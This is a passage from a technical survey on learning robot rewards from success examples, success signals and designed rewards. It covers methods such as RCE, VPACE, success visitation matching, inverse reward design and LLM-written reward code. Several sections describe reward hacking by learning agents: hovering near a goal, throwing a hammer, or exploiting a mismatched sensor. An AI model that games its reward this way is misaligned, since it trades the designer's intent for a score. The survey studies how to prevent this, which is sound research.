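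Luo and colleagues correct the robot often at first and less as it improves, and they found that short, specific corrections work better than taking over for long stretches. If the person repeatedly carries the robot all the way to success, the learner overestimates its future rewards, especially early in training, and training can become unstable. When training goes well, the share of steps the person controls falls towards zero. If that share stays level, the robot still depends on the person, and its success rate during training overstates what it can do alone.

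## What success examples leave undecided

A learner needs the probability that each state counts as success to aim for the right states. Photographs of a finished task cannot determine this probability on their own, however many there are. They also do not show the route to the goal, including how the robot can find it and what it must not damage on the way.

### How often the person was there

Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov explain in *Replacing Rewards with Examples* why the probability stays open. Let $p_U(s)$ be how often the person visits state $s$, whether or not the task is done there, and let $p_U(s\mid e=1)$ be how often $s$ appears among the success examples. By Bayes' rule,

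$$p(e=1\mid s)=\frac{p_U(s\mid e=1)}{p_U(s)}\;p_U(e=1)$$

The last factor is the share of the person's time in which the task is done. The success examples supply only the numerator of the fraction.

Suppose half of the example photographs come from shelf A and half from shelf B, and the overall success rate is 0.3. If the person spent 20% of their time at A and 60% at B, the success probability is $0.5\times0.3/0.2=0.75$ at A and $0.5\times0.3/0.6=0.25$ at B. With the same photographs but 60% of the time spent at A and 20% at B, the two probabilities swap and B becomes the better shelf.

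Knowing the overall success rate narrows this down only a little. Successes at each shelf take up 15% of the person's time, so the person must have spent between 15% and 85% of it at A. So the success probability at A can be anything from 0.18 to 1. More photographs would measure the split of successes between the shelves more precisely, but would not show how much time the person spent at each. An error in the overall rate does less harm, because it multiplies every state's probability by the same factor and doesn't change their ranking.

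A book is either on the shelf or not, but a camera image may not show which. For example, it can omit whether the book is pushed all the way in, so the same image may count as success on one occasion and failure on another. A learner that has seen only successes cannot tell this image from one that always counts as success.

### Two ways to settle it

One solution is to assume that the person visits each state as often as it occurs in the agent's own data, a frequency the agent can count. According to Eysenbach and colleagues, VICE and other earlier methods make this assumption implicitly. It implies that the person and the agent have the same abilities, which is often false. Success examples are attractive partly because they can come from someone whose abilities differ from the agent's. A person with two arms can produce examples for a robot with one, or find them on the internet.

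Suppose shelf A is at eye level and shelf B is near the floor. The person spends 30% of their time at each, so the true success probability is 0.5 at both. Because the robot's arm is low, its practice data contain A 20% of the time and B 60%. Under the assumption, the robot estimates that success is three times as likely at A as at B and favors the shelf that is harder for it to reach. Eysenbach and colleagues still found that their method worked in some experiments that violated the assumption.

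The alternative is to plan for the worst case, which they call robust example-based control. The agent looks for the policy that does best when the person's visits are as unfavourable to that policy as possible:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{p_U(s)}\;\sum_s p^\pi(s)\,\frac{p_U(s\mid e=1)}{p_U(s)}\,p_U(e=1)$$

Here $p^\pi(s)$ is the share of its discounted time that the policy spends in $s$. The worst visits turn out to be proportional to $\sqrt{p^\pi(s)\,p_U(s\mid e=1)}$. Substituting them gives a worst-case success rate of

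$$p_U(e=1)\,\big(1-\tfrac12H^2\big)^2,\qquad H^2=\sum_s\Big(\sqrt{p^\pi(s)}-\sqrt{p_U(s\mid e=1)}\Big)^2$$

$H^2$ is the squared Hellinger distance, which is zero when the two distributions are equal. Planning for the worst case therefore amounts to making the policy's visits resemble the success examples, much as GAIL makes them resemble demonstrations.

Consider a policy that spends 90% of its time at A and 10% at B. Its worst case is when the person spent 75% of their time at A and 25% at B, so that the success probability is 0.2 at A and 0.6 at B. The policy then succeeds $0.9\times0.2+0.1\times0.6=24\%$ of the time. A policy that divides its time evenly succeeds at least 30% of the time in every case.

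The even policy also still succeeds if someone later finds that the photographs from one shelf were mislabelled. However, the robot does extra work, because it visits both shelves even if the person would have been happy with the nearer one.

An agent that keeps collecting data with its current policy may drift towards the robust solution without explicitly optimizing for it. As with VICE, the estimated success probability falls in states that the policy visits often. In a small navigation task with two groups of success examples, an agent with a fixed dataset went straight to the nearer group, while one that kept collecting data visited both. Eysenbach and colleagues call their theoretical support for this effect quite weak. Their argument requires a policy that spends all its time in success states, and does not show that training would find such a policy.

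### Recursive classification of examples

VICE learns a reward and then runs reinforcement learning on it. Eysenbach and colleagues' recursive classification of examples (RCE) skips the reward and trains a classifier to predict *future* success, which is the probability that the task is done at a randomly chosen future step. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes nearer steps more likely to be chosen.

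Maximising future success is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $p(e=1\mid s)$. RCE's objective doesn't take the logarithm of this probability, as VICE's does, so it is less risk-averse. In the earlier choice between a safe push and a riskier flick that succeeds slightly more often, RCE's objective ranks the flick higher.

The classifier's output $C(s,a)$ encodes future success as the ratio $C/(1-C)$. Let $w$ be this ratio at the next step of practice, $C(s',a')/(1-C(s',a'))$. The loss is

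$$\mathcal L=-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{examples}}\big[\log C(s,a)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{practice}}\big[\gamma w\log C(s,a)+\log(1-C(s,a))\big]$$

The first term pushes $C$ towards 1 on the success examples, which are paired with actions sampled from the current policy. The second pushes $C$ towards 0 on every practice step, and the third, which contains $w$, pushes it back up more strongly when the next step looks more promising. In a state that is not among the examples, the last two terms balance when $C/(1-C)=\gamma w$.

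A perfect classifier satisfies a Bellman equation:

$$\frac{C(s,a)}{1-C(s,a)}=(1-\gamma)\,p(e=1\mid s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{C(s',a')}{1-C(s',a')}\right]$$

Suppose a robot walks along the corridor from A through B to the goal, C, and stays there, with $\gamma=0.9$. Future success is $0.1\times1+0.9\times1=1$ at C, $0+0.9\times1=0.9$ at B, and 0.81 at A. The classifier's outputs at C, B and A are 0.50, 0.47 and 0.45.

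The term $p(e=1\mid s)$ takes the place of the reward, but nobody can compute it. RCE instead averages over the success examples, which is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to averaging over practice steps weighted by this probability. This assumes that the person and the agent visit states with the same frequencies. The constant is the overall success rate. The final loss leaves it out, so even a perfect classifier learns future success only up to a common factor, but this doesn't change which action looks best. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that RCE converges when the classifier stores a separate number for each state and action, but the proof doesn't cover neural networks.

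In practice the classifier's predictions are poorly calibrated even when the policy works well. When a robot had to move an object between bins, the predictions were too low. The algorithm would usually use the lower of two classifiers' predictions, but using the higher one on this task improved performance substantially. A designer can use RCE's output to compare actions, but should not read a ratio of 0.3 as a 30% chance of success or use it to decide when the robot has finished.

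### How well RCE works

Eysenbach and colleagues tested RCE on seven simulated tasks. Five used a robot arm, for tasks such as opening a drawer and closing a box, and two used a robot hand to open a door and hammer a nail. Every method received 200 success examples per task and no rewards. The competitors included VICE, an off-policy relative of AIRL called DAC, and two methods that treat practice data as unlabelled, ORIL and PURL (Xu and Denil's correction). Another competitor, SQIL, doesn't learn a reward but gives success examples a reward of 1 and everything else 0.

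RCE did best on all seven tasks. None of the other methods made any progress on hammering or on moving an object between bins, and SQIL, the strongest of them, made progress only on the two easiest tasks. On some tasks, RCE also performed about as well with fewer examples, 20 for pushing and one for the drawer.

When the agent had only camera images, RCE learned to reach for objects whose sizes did not appear in any example. It was also the only method that made progress at clearing an object off a table. But all the methods failed on image versions of the seven harder tasks.

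In *Efficient Imitation Without Demonstrations via Value-Penalized Auxiliary Control from Examples*, Ablett, Chan and colleagues (2024) found the opposite ranking of RCE and SQIL, with SQIL almost always winning on a wider set of tasks that included several of the original ones. They also ran the original RCE code, which did no better than their own version. One likely reason the results differ is that Eysenbach and colleagues used information from ten steps ahead in RCE's training targets, which substantially improved it on some tasks, but didn't do the same for SQIL. RCE's advantage in the first study therefore can't be credited to its loss alone.

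RCE failed when Eysenbach and colleagues replaced the success examples with states drawn at random from full demonstrations. RCE treats each of these states as a success, but most frames of a person shelving a book show the arm reaching for the book or carrying it. So a robot that hovers halfway to the shelf gets as much reward as one that finishes. SQIL also did worse with these states, although its inventors designed it for demonstrations.

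### What a finished task cannot show

A person may care how a task is done as much as whether it is done. In experiments by Ablett and colleagues, a simulated hand learned to open a door by hitting the handle without grasping it, and to drive a nail by throwing the hammer. Both policies scored highly and reached the outcomes in the success examples, an open door and a driven nail. Ablett and colleagues judged that such motions would almost certainly damage a real environment.

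The researchers made the hand behave more carefully by changing its controls so that each action moved it by a small amount from its current position, instead of sending it to any position at once. This limit came from their choice of actions, and more photographs of an open door would not have imposed it.

Success examples can rule out damage only if it is visible at the end. If every photograph shows an unbroken vase, a discriminator may learn to give a low score to images with a broken one, provided that the policy breaks the vase often enough for such images to appear in training. The photographs can't show a strained motor, a loud bang or a near miss with a person's hand. The vase may also be in the examples only by accident, and then the robot avoids moving it even though nobody would mind.

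Success examples can include hints about how to reach the goal. For the drawer task, Eysenbach and colleagues placed the gripper on the handle in every success example, which showed the robot where to take hold. Their examples for the door and hammer tasks came from the last 50 steps of recorded demonstrations, so someone had already performed those tasks.

Demonstrations contain much more information about how to reach the goal. If an expert always lifts the arm over a vase, an IRL method can learn a reward that discourages the straight path. But the same recordings also contain the expert's habits and the limits of the expert's body. A one-armed robot cannot copy someone who puts a book on a shelf by holding back the neighbouring books with one hand and inserting the new one with the other. Steering the robot by remote control avoids this mismatch, but the controls introduce pauses and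 detours. Whether the learner interprets a detour as protecting the vase or correcting a slip depends on what it assumes about the expert's rationality.

### Both kinds of data on the same task

Ablett and colleagues compared the two kinds of data on two simulated block tasks. One was to unstack and restack two blocks, and the other was to insert a block into a slot with less than a millimetre to spare. All the agents had the same help with exploration. The basic agent received 200 success examples. Two others also received 200 steps from expert trajectories, one with the expert's actions and one without. A fourth received no examples but was given the true reward, which was 1 for success and 0 otherwise.

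Adding the expert data lowered peak performance, and the agent with the true reward never completed either task. Ablett and colleagues suspect a form of reward hacking, in which the agent earns the same reward for reaching an intermediate state from a demonstration as for finishing the task, and so has less incentive to finish. The failure that Eysenbach and colleagues reported with full demonstrations is consistent with this explanation.

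These results show that route information can hurt a learner that treats every recorded state as equally good. The expert data consisted of 200 separate steps, and the learners couldn't tell states on the way to the goal from the goal itself. Route information can still be useful. HIL-SERL gains a great deal from demonstrations, which it uses to guide exploration while a success classifier provides the reward.

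### Finding the goal without demonstrations

Without demonstrations, an agent may never reach the goal. On the Unlock task in *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals* (2026), two standard algorithms, PPO and SAC, never succeeded, and a third, TD-MPC2, succeeded 0.02% of the time. The paper's proposed method succeeded 87.67% of the time. It optimises a score based on signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that must hold over time, so somebody has to write the task as a formula.

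Ablett and colleagues keep to success examples and ask for more kinds of them. Besides the finished task, the person supplies examples of simple steps such as reaching, grasping, lifting and releasing. Their method, VPACE, works as follows:

1. Train a separate policy for each simple step and one for the whole task.
2. During practice, switch between these policies several times in each attempt, partly at random and partly in fixed orders such as reach, grasp, lift.
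3. Let every policy learn from all the data, whichever policy produced them.
4. After training, use only the policy for the whole task.

An arm that often grasps and lifts blocks is much more likely to stack them by chance than one that moves at random. The person roughly outlines the steps but doesn't have to perform them, and can reuse the examples of simple steps for several tasks.

The more varied data also led the network to overestimate the value of some states. With a reward of 1 at every step in a success state and $\gamma=0.99$, the highest possible value is 100, for staying in success states forever. But the network's training targets depend on its own predictions, so it can assign values above 100 to unfamiliar states. One agent learned to grasp both blocks at once, and another nearly inserted the wrong block, because the network assigned these states higher values than success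 states.

VPACE therefore penalises any predicted value above the average for the success examples. If the examples average 100 and another state gets 103, the penalty is $10\times3^2=90$, where 10 is the weight that Ablett and colleagues chose. VPACE similarly penalises impossibly low values. Without these penalties, performance on the harder block tasks got worse as training continued.

VPACE solved all the simulated block tasks consistently, while the other methods that learn from success examples varied widely between runs. A bonus for unfamiliar states did not improve SQIL. On a real arm, VPACE learned to open a drawer in about 100 minutes and a door in about 200, and SQIL learned neither. A person collected the real examples, 50 for each task and each simple step, in less than a minute. The arm used markers to locate the drawer and door, so these results do not show that the method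 works from camera images alone.

### Step-by-step rewards from success signals

A success signal is a yes or no for each attempt, given by a person or an automatic test. The learner can then account for how often it visits each state, because it records failures as well as successes. If the robot uses shelf A in 20 attempts and 15 of them succeed, the estimated success rate at A is 0.75. A person who watches the whole attempt can also answer no when the arm breaks the vase. The drawback is that a person or a test must judge every attempt, whereas a person can take photographs once before training starts.

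The signal comes only at the end of each attempt. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, turn it into a reward for every step. Their method, success visitation matching (SVM), compares where successful and failed attempts went:

$$r(s,a)=r_{\text{out}}(s)+\lambda\,\text{clip}_\beta\!\left(\log\frac{\hat w^{+}(s,a)}{\hat w^{-}(s,a)}\right)$$

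Here $r_{\text{out}}$ is 1 on success and 0 otherwise. $\hat w^{+}$ and $\hat w^{-}$ are the fractions of past successes and past failures that contained this state and action at this step. The clip keeps the logarithm between $-\beta$ and $\beta$. If 60% of successes and 15% of failures include a certain grasp, then with $\lambda=0.05$ the bonus is $0.05\times\ln4\approx0.07$.

For a robot with a camera, SVM replaces the counts with a discriminator $f$ that separates successful from failed attempts, and the logarithm with $\log f-\log(1-f)$. AIRL's reward has the same form, but SVM adds each new success to the positives and uses only failures as negatives. SVM therefore never labels the robot's own successes as failures, a problem that Żołna and colleagues measured in GAIL. The more successes Tsao and colleagues deliberately mixed into the negatives, the slower learning became.

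They prove that if the dynamics are deterministic and the learner uses exact counts, a policy that maximises the SVM reward also maximises success, whatever attempts are in the data. Once success is out of reach, no past attempt can have succeeded from there, so the bonus takes its lowest value, $-\lambda\beta$, at every remaining step. An attempt that reaches the goal gets at least this much at each step, plus 1 for success.

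The proof does not hold when the dynamics are random. Suppose a robot has pushed a book ten times, with four successes, and flicked it once, successfully. No failure contains a flick, so the flick gets the maximum bonus of 1 when $\lambda=0.05$ and $\beta=20$. If flicks actually succeed only 10% of the time, the flick's expected reward is 1.1 and the push's is about 0.39, so the policy will choose the flick. In this example, failed flicks correct the error as they enter the data. The real-robot experiments also had some randomness, and SVM worked well in them.

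Tsao and colleagues used SVM to improve pretrained policies. On 16 simulated kitchen tasks, where initial success rates ranged from 1% to 55%, the average final rate was above 80% in every scene. SVM generally beat both the plain success signal and other ways of making that signal more informative. On a real robot arm, SVM exceeded 80% success on three tasks, while the plain signal produced no improvement on two of them.

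In another test, the agents learned two simulated tasks from scratch with 200 demonstrations. GAIL did as well as SVM, even though it received no success signal. Tsao and colleagues suggest that the two rewards were nearly the same in this test because the agent always fails at first, which gives both discriminators similar data.

*Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a vision-language model, eVTA0, to predict whether an attempt will succeed from its recent images and a description of the task. At the last step, the training target is the actual outcome, and at every earlier step it is the model's own prediction for the next step. This works because the chance of success at one step is the average of the chances at the next. If an unsteady grasp leads equally often to a state with a 0.9 chance of success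 and one with a 0.3 chance, the grasp has a 0.6 chance.

The reward is the predicted probability minus 1. If the reward were just the probability, a robot that held an object for 50 steps at a predicted probability of 0.6 would collect 30 points for doing nothing. With the subtraction, it loses 20 points. The subtraction also means that attempts must not end early after a failure, as under the ALL query.

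Wu and colleagues compare eVTA0 with reward models that learn from expert demonstrations. Such models usually assume that progress rises steadily through a recording, which is reasonable when an expert performs the task but wrong when a robot lifts a bowl and then tips it over. In one such attempt, eVTA0's score rose at the grasp and fell when the bowl became unstable, while Robometer's stayed high. The table compares eVTA0 with a Robometer model fine-tuned on the same benchmarks. Its scores are correlations with a maximum of 1.

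| What the score should track | LIBERO: Robometer | LIBERO: eVTA0 | MetaWorld: Robometer | MetaWorld: eVTA0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress towards the goal | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Movement away from the goal | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| Success or failure of the robot's attempts | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.94 |

The difference also affected training on the longest LIBERO tasks. After 6,400 practice attempts, eVTA0 raised the success rate by 10.8 percentage points and a handcrafted reward raised it by 2.2 points. The plain success signal lowered it by 1.4 points, and Robometer lowered it by 13.8.

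The predictions describe the policy that produced the data, so they go out of date as the policy improves. On a real robot, Wu and colleagues kept retraining eVTA0 on new attempts, and overall success rose by 20% to 26% over the initial policy. This was 8% to 12% better than a version trained once on the same data, and 15% to 20% better in unfamiliar conditions.

SVM and eVTA0 need no demonstrations to learn the reward, but their starting policies came from demonstrations. In the LIBERO experiments, Wu and colleagues started with a policy fine-tuned on 40 demonstrations, and Tsao and colleagues started their real arm with a policy trained on more than 60,000 recorded trajectories. The starting policy has to reach the goal sometimes, because both methods learn from the contrast between success and failure. Tsao and colleagues begin with 20 attempts per task, and a policy that succeeds 1% of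 the time has an 82% chance of failing all 20.

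## Inferring intent from a designed reward

A designed reward is a formula that can score any number of attempts without a person judging each one. However, an agent that follows the formula literally may do badly wherever the designer forgot something. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues treat the formula as evidence about the *intended* reward, which is what the designer wants. The strength of this evidence depends on the environments the designer had in mind.

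### A model of the designer

"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of Alice, an engineer who writes a reward function for a robot that has to cross open country to reach a target. She expects only dirt and grass, wants the robot to avoid grass where possible, and tests the reward function on a map with just those two terrains. The robot later meets lava, which the reward function does not penalise.

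Inverse reward design (IRD) assumes that Alice chose her formula because it makes the robot behave well on the map she tested. Suppose that the intended reward is a weighted sum of features with weights $w$, and that the designed reward uses the same features with weights $\tilde w$. Let $x(\tilde w)$ be the feature counts that the robot collects on average on Alice's map when it optimises $\tilde w$. The probability that she writes $\tilde w$ is

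$$P(\tilde w\mid w)=\frac{e^{\beta\,w\cdot x(\tilde w)}}{Z(w)},\qquad Z(w)=\sum_{w'}e^{\beta\,w\cdot x(w')}$$

where the sum runs over every formula $w'$ she could have written. This is the Boltzmann model with formulas in place of actions. Alice is more likely to write a formula if it produces behaviour that scores well on the intended reward, and $\beta$ describes how reliably she picks a good one. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the probability of each intended reward once the robot has seen the formula:

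$$P(w\mid\tilde w)\;\propto\;P(\tilde w\mid w)\,P(w)$$

The prior $P(w)$ is the probability of that intended reward before the robot sees the formula. The numbers in Alice's formula affect the likelihood only through the behaviour they produce on her map. If two formulas produce the same behaviour there, they are equally good evidence for any intended reward.

### Why the normalising constant is hard to compute

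Suppose Alice could write only two formulas, one that sends the robot along the dirt and one that sends it across the grass, and she wrote the dirt formula. A first candidate for the intended reward gives 10 for the dirt path and 8 for the grass. A second gives 100 for either path. With $\beta=1$, the numerator is $e^{90}$ times larger for the second candidate, even though that candidate gives Alice no reason to prefer dirt. Dividing by $Z(w)$ corrects this. Alice writes the dirt formula with probability 0.88 under the first candidate and 0.5 under the second, so with equal priors their posterior probabilities are 64% and 36%.

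Realistic rewards have too many possible formulas to list. Six weights with ten possible values each give a million formulas, and the robot must solve a planning problem for each one to find out what behaviour it produces. If the weights can take any value, the sum becomes an integral over infinitely many planning problems.

Sampling methods for Bayesian inference usually avoid computing normalising constants by comparing two candidates at a time, so that any constant they share cancels. $Z(w)$ differs between candidates, so it does not cancel. Statisticians call the problem doubly intractable because the posterior also has its own constant, a sum over intended rewards. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2017) seems to have confused the two constants, and updated the paper's score after the authors explained the difference.

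Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors offer two approximations. The first replaces the full sum with a random sample of formulas. The second uses IRL. The robot computes how it would behave on Alice's map under her formula, treats the resulting feature counts as if they came from $\beta$ demonstrations by Alice, and runs maximum-entropy IRL on them. The more reliable it assumes she is as a designer, the larger $\beta$ is. This replaces the sum over formulas with a sum over trajectories, which existing IRL methods can compute.

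### Crossing the lava

Alice's map has no lava, so the lava count is zero for every formula she could have written. This multiplies the lava weight by zero in the numerator and in every term of $Z(w)$, so her formula leaves the prior over that weight unchanged. If the prior gives equal chances to 0 and −10, the posterior does too.

The target pays 10 and each step costs 1. A short route takes 3 steps and crosses one lava cell, while a detour takes 7 steps and crosses none. The robot's choice depends on how it uses the posterior:

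| Lava weight used for planning | Short route | Detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal reward, 0 | 7 | 3 | Cross the lava |
| Average, −5 | 2 | 3 | Take the detour |
| Worst case, −10 | −3 | 3 | Take the detour |

Averaging protects the robot here only because of the particular numbers in the example. If the chance of −10 were 30%, the short route would have an expected score of $7-3=4$ and the robot would cross, as it would for any chance below 40%. It would also cross at even odds if the detour took 9 steps and scored 1. If the prior gives equal chances to −10 and +10, the average is 0 and the robot behaves as if it had taken the formula literally. Such a prior is reasonable for a terrain that the designer never considered, because her formula contains no information about whether that terrain is good or bad.

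An average, like Lazzati and Metelli's centroid, ignores how uncertain the weights are. *Inverse Reward Design* therefore uses the worst case over a sample of weights from the posterior. This makes the robot too cautious, because it also avoids unfamiliar things that might be good, such as a giant pot of gold.

Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because changing it can change which action the robot picks. Suppose action 1 is worth 5 under one candidate reward and 3 under another, and action 2 is worth 1 and 4. The worst cases are 3 and 1, so the robot picks action 1. Subtracting action 2's value under each candidate doesn't change which action is better under either one. But action 1 is then worth 4 and −1, and action 2 is worth 0 under both, so the robot picks action 2. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors tried three reference points. The features that the robot would have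 collected on the training map worked best, probably because the training and test maps were similar.

### Experiments in Lavaland

"Inverse Reward Design" tests its method, IRD, in a grid world called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. The paper measures how often the robot entered lava, as a share of runs.

In the simplest version, the robot had a feature for each terrain, including lava. Another version, which modelled reward hacking, gave the robot two sensors that agreed on every training cell. In the test, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other, so a robot that followed the formula literally could head for the lava. The training map did not show which sensor Alice meant the robot to rely on, so the IRD robot preferred the target on which both sensors agreed. In both versions, the IRD robot entered lava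 less often than the literal robot.

The harder versions had no lava feature. Each terrain produced noisy readings in 50 dimensions, and the designer built the reward from 1,000 examples of grass, dirt and target. When the reward was a linear function of the raw readings, IRD still avoided most of the lava. It did worse when the designer first trained a terrain classifier and attached rewards to its output. The classifier had to assign each lava cell to one of the three known terrains, and there was a good chance it would label at least one as the target.

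These results show that the inference can work when the assumptions hold, but the rewards came from a program instead of a person. Another NeurIPS reviewer asked for a real-world problem with a human designer, and the one who had queried the constants also asked how to choose the prior. The choice matters because the prior alone determines what the robot believes about lava. If the prior gives no weight to rewards close to the intended one, the method cannot recover them. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors give the example of a robot that sees terrain only as red, green and blue values, for which probably no linear reward would express what Alice wants.

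The robot must also know which environments the designer considered. If it wrongly believes that Alice's map included lava on the best route, it will read the missing penalty as deliberate and cross the lava with more confidence than before.

### More evidence from the same designer

Later methods collect more evidence of Alice's intent than a single final formula. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) lets the designer write a separate formula for each environment. For example, Alice might balance speed against distance from a vase in one room and from a person in another. The learner multiplies the likelihoods of the formulas and looks for an intended reward that explains them all. This spares the designer the usual cycle of fixing the behaviour in one room and breaking it in another.

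Ratner and her colleagues also tested their approach with rewards written by real people. In studies with 30 participants on a grid world and 60 on a simulated robot arm, designing a separate formula for each environment took 51.4% less time on average than writing one for all of them. It also reduced regret, the intended reward lost compared with the best possible behaviour, by 69.8% on new environments. Some of this reduction could come from the inference rather than the separate formulas, so they also applied IRD to the single formulas. In the grid world this lowered the single formulas' regret, but separate design still did better.

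Designing a reward separately for each environment helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features. When every environment contained all five, the designer had to make every trade-off at once and the advantage disappeared. The participants also saw the desired path before they started, so the studies measured how well people can express a known behaviour as a formula, whereas designers usually also have to decide what behaviour they want.

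In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) instead ask the designer to choose from small sets of formulas. In their example, Alice wants a program to buy plane tickets. Her formula penalises price and stopovers, and it picks a $7 nonstop daytime flight from the training list. She does not notice that it has no penalty for night flights, and the program buys one from the next list. The method offers her two formulas, one that would choose a $6 flight and one that would choose an $8 flight. Both flights are worse than the $7 one, but her choice of the $8 flight shows that she dislikes flying at night. The original IRD learns only which behaviour she considers best, so it could not have learned this.

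With simulated designers, small random sets led to lower regret than the original method after as few as five questions. Choosing the most informative questions improved the results further. The answers can reveal an intended reward with hundreds of interactions between features, even when every formula the designer can choose from is a simple weighted sum. But the method cannot infer the weight of a feature that is absent from the training environment, so asking Alice more questions about a map without lava will not reveal how she values lava.

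The learner needs new environments to fill that gap. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) have it propose the environments it expects to be most informative about the intended reward, and the designer then writes a formula for each. They tested this on a simulated car merging into another lane. The current formula often failed in the proposed environments, some of which did not look difficult. In one, a nearly empty road with two other cars, the formula led to a crash.

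In a study with 14 robotics experts, rewards designed this way caused fewer violations, such as collisions and leaving the road, than rewards designed on random or crowded roads. He and Dragan kept these violation tests out of the reward, partly because the tests miss some bad driving, such as tailgating. The approach needs a simulator that can produce the conditions the designer forgot. If the simulator includes lava as a terrain, Alice may see it before the robot encounters it, but otherwise the method cannot propose it.

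### The designer's competence and the demonstrator's

IRL and IRD both assume that a person makes a roughly good choice. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) expresses both choices with the Boltzmann model. The options are the trajectories a demonstrator could have shown in IRL and the rewards a designer could have written in IRD.

Demonstrating a task and designing a reward require different skills. A demonstrator has to perform the task, often through awkward controls, so $\beta$ describes how well they move the arm. A designer does not need to be able to do the task but has to judge how the robot will behave under a reward formula. This is hard to do from the formula alone, but the designer can run the robot, watch it and revise the formula. For a patient designer, the assumption is roughly that they can recognise good behaviour in the environments they have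 tested, which most people find easier than demonstrating it. The assumption fails when behaviour looks right on screen but is wrong, or when each test takes days.

The learner can also be wrong about which rewards the designer could have written. Suppose a robot has no force sensor, so Alice cannot write a penalty for pushing too hard. A learner that assumes she could have written one will conclude from her tests that she does not mind hard pushing. Jeon and colleagues warn of the same risk with demonstrations, where the learner has to guess which trajectories the person could have shown.

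Real designers also make systematic mistakes, which the model does not allow for. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) observed experts designing rewards under controlled conditions. The experts typically judged how good each state and action was by itself, whereas a reinforcement learning agent maximises total reward. Suppose a designer gives 0.5 for each step spent holding a book near the shelf and 10 for putting it in, after which the attempt ends. Each number looks sensible, but hovering near the shelf for 100 steps earns 50, so an agent trained long enough will learn to hover.

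Booth and colleagues also found that experts overfit their rewards. A reward tuned by trial and error with one learning algorithm may contain terms that help only that algorithm, and it may work badly with another. IRD could allow for this in principle, because the formula for $x(\tilde w)$ can describe any agent, including a poor learner. If the formula assumes a near-perfect planner, IRD may wrongly treat a term that Alice added to help a struggling learner as something she wants.

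The choice of $\beta$ matters for both kinds of expert. Mindermann and colleagues note that setting it too low wastes information, while setting it too high can lead the learner to overfit the answers. The value of $\beta$ can also affect which data to collect. According to *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), how reliably the person chooses can affect whether a demonstration or a comparison between two behaviours is more informative.

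### For and against writing the reward down

A designed reward has the advantage that people can read it. A colleague can see that Alice's formula has no term for lava and add one in a single line. With a reward network, the colleague would have to test how it scores lava and would need new data to change the score. An auditor can compare two versions of a formula and see what changed. A designed reward also doesn't require an expert demonstration, so a designer can ask for a lap time that no driver has achieved or a proof that nobody has found.

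A designer can read each term in a reward and still fail to foresee their combined effect, as the hovering robot shows. Foreseeing it is harder when the reward has a dozen terms and the designer has tuned their weights against one another.

A formula also cannot include a condition that nobody thought of. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that the intended reward is too complex to write down exactly. In its model, once the intended reward is known, the designed reward carries no further information about the environment in which the agent will act. In IRD, by contrast, the designer has studied one environment closely, so the formula is good evidence of the intended reward there. If the robot's new environment has little in common with that one, Alice's knowledge of dirt and grass gives the robot little protection.

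Other conditions, such as a clean floor, are easy to name but hard to measure. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, point out that a robot can make every washing motion correctly and still leave a cup dirty. A designer who cannot measure cleanliness will be tempted to reward the motions instead.

The agent may then exploit the difference between what the formula measures and what the designer wants. DeepMind (2020) attributes such behaviour to the specification of the task and not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines reward hacking as the existence of a state and action for which the designed reward $\hat R$ is far above the intended reward $R^*$. To measure how much this affects a policy, it averages the size of the gap over the states and actions that the policy visits:

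$$\mathcal L(\pi)=\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\pi}\big[\,|\hat R(s,a)-R^*(s,a)|\,\big]$$

If the intended penalty for lava is 10, the designed and intended rewards differ by 10 on one of the short route's three steps, or about 3.3 per step on average. On the detour, the average difference is 0 with the same formula. A flawed formula is therefore harmless until a policy reaches the states where it is wrong. More capable agents are often better at reaching those states, and they can earn more designed reward than weaker agents but less intended reward, so a formula that worked with one learner may fail with a more capable one.

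Learned success classifiers have the same weakness, but VICE can correct its classifier with data from the policy, whereas someone has to notice the problem in a formula and rewrite it.

### Reward code written by language models

Language models can now do much of the writing. Eureka, a system that Ma, Liang and colleagues introduced in 2023, used GPT-4 to design rewards for simulated robots in four steps:

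1. Give the language model the simulator's source code and a description of the task, and ask for several reward programs.
2. Train a policy on each program.
3. Report the policy's score on the task and how each term of the reward changed during training.
4. Ask for improved versions of the best program, and repeat.

Eureka's rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. But step 3 depends on a task score written by a person. This score is often 1 for success and 0 otherwise. Booth and colleagues point out that such a score matches the goal exactly but is hard to learn from. Eureka finds a reward that is easier to learn from and leads to a high score. The language model replaces the designer's trial and error, but a person still defines success, and any omissions in that definition remain.

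Automating the search doesn't remove the risk of overfitting, because Eureka also selects rewards by how well they work with a particular learning algorithm. The language model receives numbers rather than a view of the robot, so it may not detect violent or unnatural motion in a high-scoring policy. Eureka's successor, DrEureka (2024), prompts the language model to include safety terms in the reward and to set how much the simulator's physics varies, so that the policy works on a real robot. FLORA limits the damage from bad code by using the program only for potential-based shaping.

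A language model that writes rewards is also a designer in the sense of IRD. A robot could treat the model's code as evidence, but $\beta$ would then have to describe the language model's mistakes, which may differ from a person's.

### Automatic checks for language models

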